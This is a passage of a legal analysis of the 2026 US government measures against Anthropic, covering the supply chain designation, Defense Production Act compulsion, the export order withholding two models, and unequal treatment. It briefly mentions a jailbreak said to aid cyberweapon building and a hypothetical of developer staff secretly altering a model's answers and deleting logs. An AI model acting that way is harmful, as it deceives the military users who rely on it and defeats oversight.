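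The date of the materials also weakens the claim that the Department gave notice as soon as it could. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists March 19 as the deadline for the Department to answer Anthropic's emergency motion. Michael's four-page memorandum had existed since March 2, and the government later publicly filed the whole administrative record in California. The Department could have attached the memorandum to its first notice.

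### Was the missing notice harmless?

Anthropic also argued that the Department had violated Section 4713 by claiming urgency to skip the advance notice. The majority answered that any such error was harmless because Anthropic had seen the materials in March and responded, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on June 3. The company had "already mounted a failed challenge," so it could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

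The best argument for this reasoning is that the court knew Hegseth had seen Anthropic's response and wasn't persuaded, although by then the company had explained that it could not reach deployed models. In *Hesai* and the first Iranian case, nobody knew how the secretary would have reacted to a proper response. The Supreme Court also held in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009) that a person challenging an agency's mistake normally has to show that it caused harm.

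But a refusal in June is poor evidence of what Hegseth would have done in March. By June he had publicly denounced Anthropic, and his lawyers were defending the designation in two courts. Changing course would have been embarrassing and might have weakened the government's case in California. He may have been just as unwilling to change his mind in February, but if that makes the error harmless, then the more stubborn an official is, the more safely he can skip a hearing.

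The rule would also be easy to exploit. An agency could exclude a supplier without notice, invite a response, reject it, and then cite the rejection as proof that the missing notice made no difference. If the agency accepted the response instead, it would lift the exclusion, and the supplier would have little left to sue about. An agency that offered some kind of hearing later would almost never face consequences for failing to give notice first.

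Even a hearing that Anthropic was bound to lose would have delayed the exclusion. Anthropic was excluded under Section 4713 for three months before Hegseth answered its objections. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Supreme Court held that students suspended without a hearing could recover a token sum even if they deserved the suspension. Federal agencies are mostly immune from such claims, but the case shows that a hearing can matter even when it wouldn't change the outcome.

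*Hesai* is hard to reconcile with the majority's approach. The Pentagon argued there that its error was harmless because Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the decision. Garcia refused to require such evidence, since a complete failure to follow a required procedure is harmless only if there is no doubt that it made no difference. The Pentagon had also put Hesai on a new list in June 2026 and given reasons, and the court still ruled for the company. The later decision in Anthropic's case is better evidence that the error was harmless, because Hegseth made it after considering a full response to the Department's materials.

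D.C. Circuit panels normally have to follow earlier ones, and *Hesai* came out about five weeks before the Anthropic ruling. The cases differ because Section 4713 has an express exception for urgency, which the law in *Hesai* lacked, and because the military was using Claude in its operations. The conflict is still a conventional reason for the full court to review the case. As CCIA points out, Henderson's dissent dealt only with the statutory definition, so the split vote is little evidence of how strong the majority's position on notice is.

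In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic complains that an American company with a strong record of government work received less procedural protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations." That is true of timing, because the D.C. Circuit required notice to the Iranian groups before their designations. But a terrorist designation has far worse consequences, including frozen assets and prison for people who help the group, and *Mathews* requires more procedure when more is at stake. The groups also stayed on the list after winning. Anthropic's comparison is more persuasive on the justification for delaying notice. In 2001, the government had to show a specific need to postpone notice to alleged terrorists, and the Department should have to show at least as much for a supplier it had cleared for Top Secret work.

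### Foreign and domestic companies

Being foreign is not enough to lose due process rights, although Lin linked the lack of a hearing in Section 3252 to its mostly foreign targets. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit held that a foreign organization without property or presence in the United States has no constitutional rights. Two years later it gave due process protection to the Iranian groups, one of which had an office in Washington. In Hesai's case, the court treated corporations as "persons" under the Fifth Amendment and made no exception for Hesai, a Chinese company with an American subsidiary.

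An American developer therefore has the easiest claim to due process, but it does not automatically get more procedure than a foreign company that also has rights. Nationality may still affect the government's reasons for delaying notice. A foreign supplier might move assets or records beyond the reach of American courts once warned. Anthropic's headquarters, staff and executives are in the United States, and a court can order it to preserve its records.

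Lin also mentioned hostile parties that do little federal contracting. The amount of contracting a company does affects how much it loses from an exclusion, but under *Hesai* a company can have a protected interest without existing contracts. A new American AI company that has never sold to the Pentagon could also lose the right to compete.

### Can AI's speed or secrecy justify waiting?

The courts in these cases let the government postpone a hearing when a warning could let someone move money or a yacht, or when a diplomatic situation was too volatile to wait. They did not recognize the speed of AI development as a reason for delay. A developer may release several models in a year, but the Department doesn't have to install any of them while it waits for a letter. Fast progress may make a hearing more useful, because officials are more likely to rely on outdated or mistaken ideas about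 how a model works.

Secrecy mostly affects what the government discloses. Under the Iranian rulings, an agency can withhold classified evidence but must normally provide the rest on time. Because AI models are opaque, the developer's response is more useful on some questions than others. Anthropic could explain who controls the servers and how a new version reaches the military, and officials could check both, but it could not prove in a letter that Claude has no hidden tendencies.

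In a real AI emergency, the Department could act first and give the developer its hearing afterward. Suppose a developer ran a model for military operations on its own servers, and the Department found evidence that employees were secretly altering the model's answers. A warning would give them time to change the model back and delete the logs, so the Department could stop using the model and secure the evidence at once.

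## Can the government force a developer to supply or withhold a model?

A developer that the government excludes loses a customer but can still decide what to sell and to whom. In 2026 the government claimed power over that decision too. In February Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude without its usage restrictions, and in June the Commerce Department ordered the company to withhold its two newest models from foreign nationals. Both demands relied on statutes that Congress wrote for other industries, so much of the legal argument is about how far those statutes apply to AI developers.

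### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to direct steel, aluminum and factory time to the Korean War. The Act contains several powers that differ greatly in strength, and *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) analyzes them separately.

The Pentagon most often uses the power to give a contract a priority rating, which requires the supplier to fill that order before those of its other customers. If Anthropic's servers were overloaded, for example, the government could have its prompts processed before a bank's. Agencies already use priority orders for software, and the power to issue them is well established, but it would not have helped Hegseth because his complaint was not about delays.

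The same section of the act also lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by any company he finds capable of performing it, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defense. The government rationed copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Courts have had few chances to define the limits of these powers.

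Another part of the act lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order, since rescinded, that required AI developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Rozenshtein notes that Republicans called this overreach, though a duty to report is much milder than a forced sale.

The act sets a low bar for using the power to compel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president need only deem an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." The statute also requires him to find that a material is scarce and critical, but only if he is controlling its general distribution in the civilian market, which an order for the military's own copy of Claude would not do. A bill that a House committee approved 41-0 in April would limit the power to natural disasters,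 public health emergencies and national emergencies that the president declares. The last category might not restrain a president much, because he decides when to declare a national emergency.

Most of the act is also about to expire. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of a stopgap law, moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the president signed the stopgap on September 2. If the final text kept that date and Congress does not act again, agencies will then lose the power to issue new priority contracts. The law firm Haynes Boone says they could arguably still place priority orders under existing contracts.

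### Dropping a contract term or retraining the model

Hegseth's threat could have meant ordering Anthropic either to supply the same Claude under a contract without usage restrictions or to train a new Claude that refused less.

The legal question for the milder order is whether Claude without restrictions is the same product Anthropic already sells. The government would argue that it is, because the weights are identical and only the contract terms change. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no one an unrestricted Claude. Federal regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. But the Commerce Department, which runs the priority system for most industries, can direct the company to accept the order anyway. Rozenshtein quotes another legal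 analyst, Charlie Bullock, who thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk," but Rozenshtein finds that the broad wording on allocation arguably favors the government.

The government's position is stronger because the two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract, not in the model. But almost any contract term can be described as separate from the product. If the president can delete a usage restriction on that basis, he can presumably delete a warranty limit or a ban on resale, and Congress may not have meant to give him that much control over private contracts.

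An order to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend. The government could point to the act's definition of "services," which includes developing a critical technology item. Some agencies have also taken the view that companies may have to accept orders for things they don't normally make. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, argues that if Congress wanted the government to have such a power, it should have said so clearly. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also skeptical when officials claim vast powers based on ambiguous text.

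The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which helps courts carry out their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order, finding that the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer." The Defense Production Act is a better basis because it expressly allows some compulsion, but the magistrate's reluctance to make a company build something that undermines its own product would be relevant under either law.

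Hegseth had asked Anthropic only for different contract terms, but the lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) described the February threat as an attempt to make the company "redesign the safety architecture of its product," and as probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in US history. That would be a fair description of forced retraining.

### Essential and dangerous at the same time

The government never issued an order under the act. According to Lawfare, it had apparently dropped the idea by February 27 in favor of the supply chain risk designation and the government-wide ban.

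Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the threat to use the Defense Production Act inconsistent with the designation, because using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. Lin counted this inconsistency among several signs that the government did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models. Rozenshtein had pointed out the same tension two days before the government announced the designation.

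The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, because a military can badly need a product and distrust the company that makes it, and might want to compel supply for that reason. This reasoning is strongest for a copy of Claude that the Department had already tested, since the company couldn't alter it. It makes little sense for future versions, because the Department would be forcing a company it suspected of sabotage to train the models that soldiers rely on. By the summer, the government's case rested on the danger of those future versions.

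### What the steel seizure case would mean for an order

Anthropic could also have argued that the president lacked the power to give such an order. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Hours before a nationwide steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, arguing that a strike would leave troops in Korea short of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three.

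Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential acts into three categories:

- The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized what he does.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he can rely only on his own constitutional authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," where the result may depend on circumstances.
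- The president's power is weakest when he acts against what Congress has decided.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had passed statutes on taking private property and Truman had not followed them. One was the Defense Production Act, which then let the president requisition property through a procedure the government had found too cumbersome.

Suppose the president ordered Anthropic to deliver Claude to the military with no usage restrictions. If he used the act properly and a court agreed that it covers new terms for an existing model, his legal authority would be at its strongest. Anthropic would then have to show that the order violated one of its constitutional rights.

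Forced retraining is harder to classify. The government could argue that Congress hasn't addressed it. Anthropic could answer that Congress has already set out how the president may compel production, and that he can't add other methods. The government's case would be much weaker if the president bypassed the Defense Production Act, or ignored one of its limits, and relied on his role as commander in chief. Truman made that argument when he seized the steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court rejected it even though the military plainly needed steel.

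Seizing a model's weights would most resemble the steel mill seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire in 1953. The Military Selective Service Act still allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders for articles or materials, but that wording fits a chip factory better than model weights.

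Anthropic lost a claim based on *Youngstown* against the president's order that agencies stop using Claude. Judge Lin held that exceeding a statute is not automatically a constitutional violation, and that the company's passing references to procurement laws did not show that the president had clearly exceeded his own authority. An order to supply a model would be easier to challenge, because commandeering a private company's product is close to Truman's seizure of the steel mills, while telling agencies which software to use is part of managing the executive branch.

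### Would the government have to pay?

A valid order can still be a taking that requires compensation. Model weights are valuable largely because competitors don't have them, so the most relevant case is about trade secrets.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a chemical company objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's use and disclosure of safety data it had submitted on its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government can take them by revealing them. The result depended on what Monsanto was entitled to expect. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. The Court found no taking for data submitted after 1978, because the law by then specified how the agency would use the data, and Monsanto chose to submit it in return for permission to sell its products.

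*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) is more favorable to owners. A federal program meant to stabilize prices had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year, without guaranteed payment. The Court held that the government must pay when it takes goods, just as it must when it takes land. The government cited *Monsanto* to argue that growers accepted the program in return for being allowed to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling raisins, unlike selling "dangerous pesticides," is not a special government benefit.

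These cases would give Anthropic a good claim if the government took a copy of Claude's weights and gave it to a rival. A court would probably reason from *Monsanto* rather than *Horne*, because Anthropic would still have its own copy, but the secret would be worth much less. A contract promising confidentiality would strengthen the claim. If the Department used its existing copy without restrictions and paid the normal price, the claim would be small, because compensation is based on market value, not the owner's moral objections.

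The danger of frontier AI could reduce this protection. If Congress required every developer to submit safety data before selling a powerful model, the government could compare the models to pesticides and rely on *Monsanto*. The comparison is weaker if the government demands the model's weights, because the condition in *Monsanto* covered information about a product's hazards, not the product itself. Even a developer with a strong claim would normally get money rather than an injunction, so the Takings Clause may require the government to pay the company but doesn't give the company a right to refuse.

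### The order to withhold Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. By the company's account, the letter required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national inside or outside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone.

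The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two accounts of how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could help make a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government published no evidence that would settle the dispute.

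It did not publish the letter or its legal basis either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) infers that Commerce used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its main authority over goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Lutnick's later letter ending the restrictions supports this inference. In it, he told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

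Export law can apply to people inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in San Francisco, the rules treat this as an export to the engineer's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. It has used these letters fairly regularly to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security describes the power as covering activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The regulations also allow the letters on some other grounds, including certain military uses, but a jailbreak that helps with hacking doesn't obviously fit any of these grounds.

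The order's breadth was new. Export rules normally treat lawful permanent residents like citizens, but Anthropic's description of the letter mentions no exception for them. The order was also the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. A Biden administration rule had put the weights of some models on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

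### Is using a model remotely an export?

The answer depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Sending model weights abroad is the easiest case, because a foreign buyer with the weights and enough computing power could run the model without Anthropic. People who use Claude over the internet never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected almost none of Anthropic's customers, though it would have affected some of its foreign employees.

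Commerce could instead treat a model's answers as the export. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools, so an answer explaining how to build one might qualify. But most answers have nothing to do with weapons, so the government would have to justify blocking all of them by arguing that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous ones.

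The broadest theory is that any foreign use of a controlled model is an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers who use American software on American servers. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it. Courts are cautious about inferring much from a bill that only one chamber has passed, but the government has no equally good evidence for its position.

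### Limits on court review

The 2018 act exempts export orders from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which are the usual basis for challenging an agency's decision and the one on which Anthropic won part of its California case. A judge therefore cannot set an export order aside merely because the agency explained it badly or ignored the evidence.

Constitutional claims remain available. A company can also argue that officials acted entirely outside their statutory powers, but it has to show a clear violation, not just a better reading of an ambiguous law. A Chinese textile maker tried this after Commerce put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labor, and the D.C. Circuit refused to block the listing in 2022. Anthropic would have had a better argument, because it is doubtful that remote use is an export at all, but the standard is hard to meet when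 the dispute is over what a broad regulation means.

Export decisions can depend on secret intelligence and affect relations with other countries, and a court can't undo the transfer of a weapon design. These reasons for limiting judicial review apply more strongly to model weights, which nobody can recall after a theft, than to a hosted service that Anthropic can switch off at any time.

### No licensing system, then a license requirement

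Ten days before the letter, the president signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary scheme for previewing new models. According to HSF Kramer, the preview could last up to 30 days, and the order expressly created no mandatory licensing, clearance or permit requirement. Anthropic had shown the government its new model before release.

The disclaimer probably gave Anthropic no enforceable right, because it described that executive order's own effect and left Commerce's existing powers unchanged. But developers now know that a model can go through a voluntary preview and still face a license requirement days after its release. HSF Kramer therefore questions how voluntary the scheme is. The firm also cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger its release of GPT-5.6, beginning with a small group of approved organizations. A developer that receives such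 a request has no order to challenge.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On June 26 the government let it offer Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users. On June 30, after 18 days, Commerce dropped the license requirement for both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce did this once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

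As a result, Anthropic never got a ruling on whether the order was lawful. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue over its loss of access. Because the restrictions ended, a court probably had little left to decide, although judges can sometimes hear a dispute that is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for review.

No general licensing rule for releasing frontier models appears to have followed by early December 2026. Developers still have no public standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before Commerce intervenes. Some may prepare by checking who their users are. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises other companies to consider similar controls. With these controls in place, a future order might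 not cut off American users, but they would have to prove that they are American.

### Is a release license a prior restraint?

A rule that developers need permission to release a model could be a prior restraint, like the order against *The Progressive*. However, court rulings on source code do not settle the question for model weights or outputs.

The argument for treating an order to withhold a model as a prior restraint is that people use models to write, study and get answers about politics, so an official who can block a release can block all of those uses at once. The Supreme Court has long worried that officials with such power will favor speakers they like. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, it held that a censor must act quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. The June order had none of these protections. Informal pressure can also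 count as a prior restraint. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors lists of objectionable ones, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution.

The opposing argument is that a license can regulate what a product does, as it does for drugs and aircraft. If a model can break into a hospital's computers, the government can restrict it for that reason, regardless of the views in its output. The Court accepted a similar distinction in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), when New York wanted to close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. It held that the closure did not require First Amendment review, partly because the owner could sell the same books elsewhere. Anthropic could likewise have kept publishing essays and offering its older models.

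Both arguments are partly right, and the result should depend on what the license is for. A rule that covered only models with a proven ability to carry out serious cyberattacks would be much more like product regulation than censorship. It would still need clear criteria. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court said that even when park permits are issued without regard to a speaker's message, officials need adequate standards and courts must be able to review their decisions. A secret letter under a statute that blocks most review would be hard to defend under that test if a court thought the First Amendment applied.

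The government's export theory could make its First Amendment problem worse. To apply export controls to ordinary users, Commerce may have to argue that Claude's answers are controlled "information." In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court treated a ban on teaching specialized knowledge as a content-based restriction on speech and reviewed it strictly before upholding it. The weights are easier to regulate as a product, but controlling them would not have cut off the users the government was worried about.

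A First Amendment claim also depends on who loses access. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a Canadian company would struggle to bring a speech claim for its staff in Toronto. Foreign residents of the United States do have these rights, as do the American customers who lost Fable 5. The government could blame the Americans' loss on Anthropic's inability to check nationality, but that explanation is less convincing because it gave the company only 90 minutes.

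### Comparing the two powers

For the demands officials made in 2026, forced supply had a clearer statutory basis than forced withholding. The Defense Production Act expressly allows the president to make companies accept contracts and to set conditions, and the main doubt was whether the president could use those conditions to remove a seller's usage restrictions. The June order depended on treating remote use of a model as an export, which the law had not traditionally done. For other demands, withholding has the clearer basis. For example, Commerce has much clearer authority to stop a developer from shipping weights to China than the president has to make it retrain a model.

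A developer has fewer remedies against an order to withhold a model than against an order to supply one. The Defense Production Act, unlike export law, does not bar ordinary judicial review, and a company normally has days to accept or reject a priority order. The company is paid for what it supplies, and the act protects it from lawsuits by customers whose deliveries were delayed by a government order. A developer under an export order usually gets nothing for lost sales. In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected a takings claim by arms importers whose permits the government had revoked, because they had never had a protected right to keep importing. A developer would have an even weaker claim over an 18-day suspension.

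An export order is also riskier to defy than a Defense Production Act order because the penalties are heavier. A willful violation of the Act's priority rules can bring a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, while the maximum under the export law is 20 years and $1 million. Rozenshtein expected that a company facing a formal Defense Production Act order would comply under protest and ask a judge to block it within days. After the June letter, Anthropic would have had to seek the same relief without access to the order's reasons and on much narrower legal grounds.

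## Can the government treat one frontier developer worse than its rivals?

The Department of War excluded Anthropic partly because of features that all frontier developers share, yet OpenAI announced a deal with the Department within hours of Hegseth's post. The government therefore needs a further reason, one that applies to Anthropic but not to its competitors, to justify treating Anthropic differently.

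A feature that all developers share can still be part of the reason for treating one of them differently. Every driver can speed, but a state suspends the licenses only of those who keep doing it. The government may also address a common problem in stages. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that restricted opticians but exempted sellers of ready-made glasses, because reform may take "one step at a time." The Department could hardly use that defense, because it was signing up one supplier of black-box models while expelling another.

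But unequal treatment is not automatically illegal. Section 4713's definition of a supply chain risk does not require an agency head to compare a supplier with its competitors or to exclude every company that meets the definition. A developer challenging unequal treatment has to find a requirement of equal treatment outside that definition.

### Lost trust

The government also argued that it no longer trusted Anthropic. According to the Northern District of California, it attributed this distrust to the company's usage restrictions, its questioning of the Department's position, the CDC's trouble with refused prompts, and the executive's question about a military operation.

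Anthropic's questions and its refusal of the contract term set it apart from its rivals, and either could make a customer prefer another supplier. A rival's public model could just as easily have refused to answer questions about pathogens, so the CDC episode doesn't distinguish Anthropic.

Distrust can be a lawful reason to treat one company worse, but under federal procurement rules officials normally have to base it on conduct they can prove. Before awarding a contract, an official must find that the company has a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. An agency can also debar a company from federal contracts for fraud, false statements or serious failures to perform. Refusing a contract term is not a listed ground, though a catch-all covers other serious causes. If the company disputes the facts, the agency generally has to show that they are more likely true than not,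 and a debarment normally lasts no more than three years. The Section 3252 designation, by contrast, rested on a prediction and had no end date.

The military also kept relying on Claude. Just Security's *The War on Anthropic* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the military used the model in an attack on Iran the day after Hegseth's post. This suggests that commanders trusted the copies they already had, though it does not prove that the distrust was invented, because an army can't replace its software immediately.

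### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published excerpts from its Pentagon agreement on February 28 and announced stronger surveillance terms a few days later, after public criticism. It has not published the full contract.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Military uses allowed, except those the usage policy forbids | All lawful purposes |
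| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially bought data |
| Control during use | None on the Department's systems | OpenAI runs its own safeguards on a cloud service and can update them |

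The limits on surveillance are fairly similar, but the limits on weapons differ. Anthropic's ban applied regardless of the law. OpenAI's limit depends on existing rules, and the main one, a Department directive from 2023, does not prohibit autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a senior review of some systems. OpenAI says its contract preserves these rules as they stood at signing, so the Department could not loosen the limit by changing its policy. The published excerpt cites the directive by date, which supports that reading, but does not specify what happens if the Department replaces it.

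Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, defended the different treatment when OpenAI announced the deal. He argued that OpenAI had tied its safeguards to existing law and policy, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that a private company and its chief executive would interpret. He also said Anthropic had rejected the same compromise.

This difference is real and gives the Department a good reason to buy from OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees, "You don't get to weigh in on that," referring to military operations they might support or oppose, according to a CNBC transcript quoted by the technology policy blog Techdirt. A commander would find that attitude easier to work with than Anthropic's.

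But it does not make OpenAI less able to interfere. OpenAI says that its cloud arrangement lets it check whether the military is respecting its limits, and that staff with security clearances are involved in the work. Anthropic had no comparable access. If the danger was that a developer might interfere during an operation, as Michael's memorandum warned, OpenAI's arrangement was riskier than Anthropic's.

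Amodei gave his staff another explanation in the memo that leaked in March. He said the government disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported President Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. OpenAI's experience partly contradicts him. Altman had said publicly that his company shared Anthropic's red lines, and OpenAI opposed the supply chain designation, yet the Department still signed with OpenAI. This supports the D.C. Circuit majority's view that Anthropic's refusal mattered more than its opinions, though Altman was also much friendlier to the Department.

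In a dissent quoted by Bot Mutiny, Judge Henderson worried that whichever company took Anthropic's place would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." OpenAI may therefore have less bargaining power when its agreement comes up for renewal than it had in February.

### Did the June order single out Anthropic?

The June export order covered only Anthropic's models. Just Security wrote at the time that it was unclear why Commerce had chosen them over other companies', and that some people suspected a connection with the February dispute. The letter arrived nine days after Hegseth refused to reconsider his designation, which encourages that suspicion.

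The difference in treatment may also have an innocent explanation. Techdirt reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, alerted the government to the jailbreak. Amazon had no obvious reason to help officials punish a company it had invested in, and a warning about one developer's models naturally leads to action on those models. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger its release of GPT-5.6, which suggests that its worries went beyond Anthropic, although OpenAI received only a request.

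Better evidence would be whether Commerce checked competing models for the same weakness. Anthropic said other public models could find the same software flaws. If officials knew this and did nothing about those models, the company would have a good argument that they had singled it out. Without such evidence, the claim of deliberate targeting is much weaker here than it is for the February measures.

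### A class of one

Equal protection cases usually concern groups, but a single person or company can bring one. Grace Olech asked her Illinois village to connect her home to the water supply. The village demanded the right to use a 33-foot strip of her land (an easement), although it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. She said officials were retaliating against her for an earlier lawsuit.

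In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let Olech's claim proceed, holding that a "class of one" can sue if the government intentionally treated it differently from others in a similar position without a rational basis. Justice Stephen Breyer worried that this could turn ordinary zoning disputes into constitutional cases, but he agreed with the result because Olech had also alleged ill will.

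Anthropic would struggle with both parts of the test. OpenAI accepted the contract term that Anthropic refused, so the two suppliers were not in the same position, and wanting a model without usage restrictions is a rational reason to treat them differently. Anthropic has a better argument if the companies are compared on the risk of secret sabotage, because the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models.

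*Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008) is a further obstacle. Anup Engquist lost her state job in a reorganization, and a jury found that officials had treated her differently for arbitrary or vindictive reasons. The Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, holding that public employees cannot bring class-of-one claims. Managing staff involves many subjective decisions about individuals, and the Court did not want judges reviewing them all for consistency. Similarly, the Court said, a driver ticketed for speeding on a busy highway has no equal protection claim just because other speeders were not stopped.

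The Supreme Court has not decided whether *Engquist* applies to contractors. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, applied it to a Georgia paving company within three months of the decision. The reasoning fits contractors because choosing a supplier also involves judgment about reliability, and the Court already treats contractors much like employees in free speech cases. A class-of-one challenge to the Department's own purchasing decisions would probably fail.

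*Engquist* is less of an obstacle when the government regulates. Lin cited the case for this distinction when she held that the measures against Anthropic went beyond contracting. Hegseth's ban on private dealings with the company was effectively regulation, and so was the June order. Commerce could still compare its one-company letters to the officer's speeding tickets, because both depend on discretion in individual cases.

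The most useful recent precedent involves Perkins Coie, a law firm that had represented President Trump's political opponents. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to seek to end contracts with the firm and to make other contractors disclose their business with it. Beryl Howell, a federal judge in Washington, struck down the order that May, partly on equal protection grounds, and the government appealed. Trump openly criticized the firm's clients and past work in the order, much as he attacked Anthropic's politics in his post. But Howell also found retaliation for protected speech, so the equal protection claim was not essential to the result. That may be why Anthropic did not bring an equal protection claim in California. None of the five counts in its complaint alleged a bill of attainder either.

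### Laws that name a company

Companies that Congress has named in a law usually lose when they challenge it under the ban on bills of attainder, because courts find that the law was not a punishment.

In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit upheld Congress's ban on the Russian company's products in federal systems. The court considered whether the ban resembled traditional punishments, whether it reasonably served some other purpose, and whether the record showed that Congress meant to punish the company. It found that Congress was protecting government computers from the Russian government, which could exploit the antivirus software's access to them with or without Kaspersky's cooperation. Congress therefore did not need proof that Kaspersky had done anything wrong. It also did not have to deal with every risky software company at once. Kaspersky could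 still sell to customers other than the US government.

Congress went further against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. A 2018 law stopped agencies from buying Huawei's equipment and from contracting with companies that used it as an important part of their systems. A federal judge in Texas upheld the law in *Huawei v. United States* (2020), reasoning that Congress had limited federal spending and had not shut the company out of its trade. Like Hegseth's ban, the law affected contractors' private choices, but it concerned their use of certain equipment, whereas Hegseth forbade them any commercial activity with Anthropic, including selling it office furniture.

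If Congress named Anthropic in a similar law, the government could not use foreign control to justify it and would have a weaker argument about access. The law might still survive. In 2010 the Second Circuit upheld a ban on federal funding for ACORN, an American community organizing group, partly because ACORN got only about a tenth of its money from the government.

Lawmakers would have to avoid anything resembling the law in *United States v. Lovett* (1946). Congress had cut off the salaries of three named federal employees whom a House committee considered subversive, and the Supreme Court struck down the law as a bill of attainder. A ban on government purchases of Claude would be much easier to defend than a law forbidding private companies to deal with Anthropic because of its politics.

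Congress has not passed such a law. The Constitution says that no bill of attainder shall be "passed," a word that refers to legislative action, and appeals courts have generally refused to apply the ban to executive agencies. An article in Just Security argues that the ban should also cover the president, because he should not be able to do alone what he and Congress may not do together. Justice Hugo Black made a similar argument in a 1951 case about the attorney general's decision to put several organizations on a list of Communist groups. The Court ruled for the organizations, but most of the justices in the majority did not adopt Black's theory.

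Black's point has moral force, but the ban would work badly if applied to agencies. Legislatures rarely pass laws against a single company, while agencies act against single companies whenever they debar a contractor or fine a polluter. Courts would have to decide almost every case on whether the measure was punishment. Due process also already protects companies from executive punishment without a hearing.

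### Arguments that remain open

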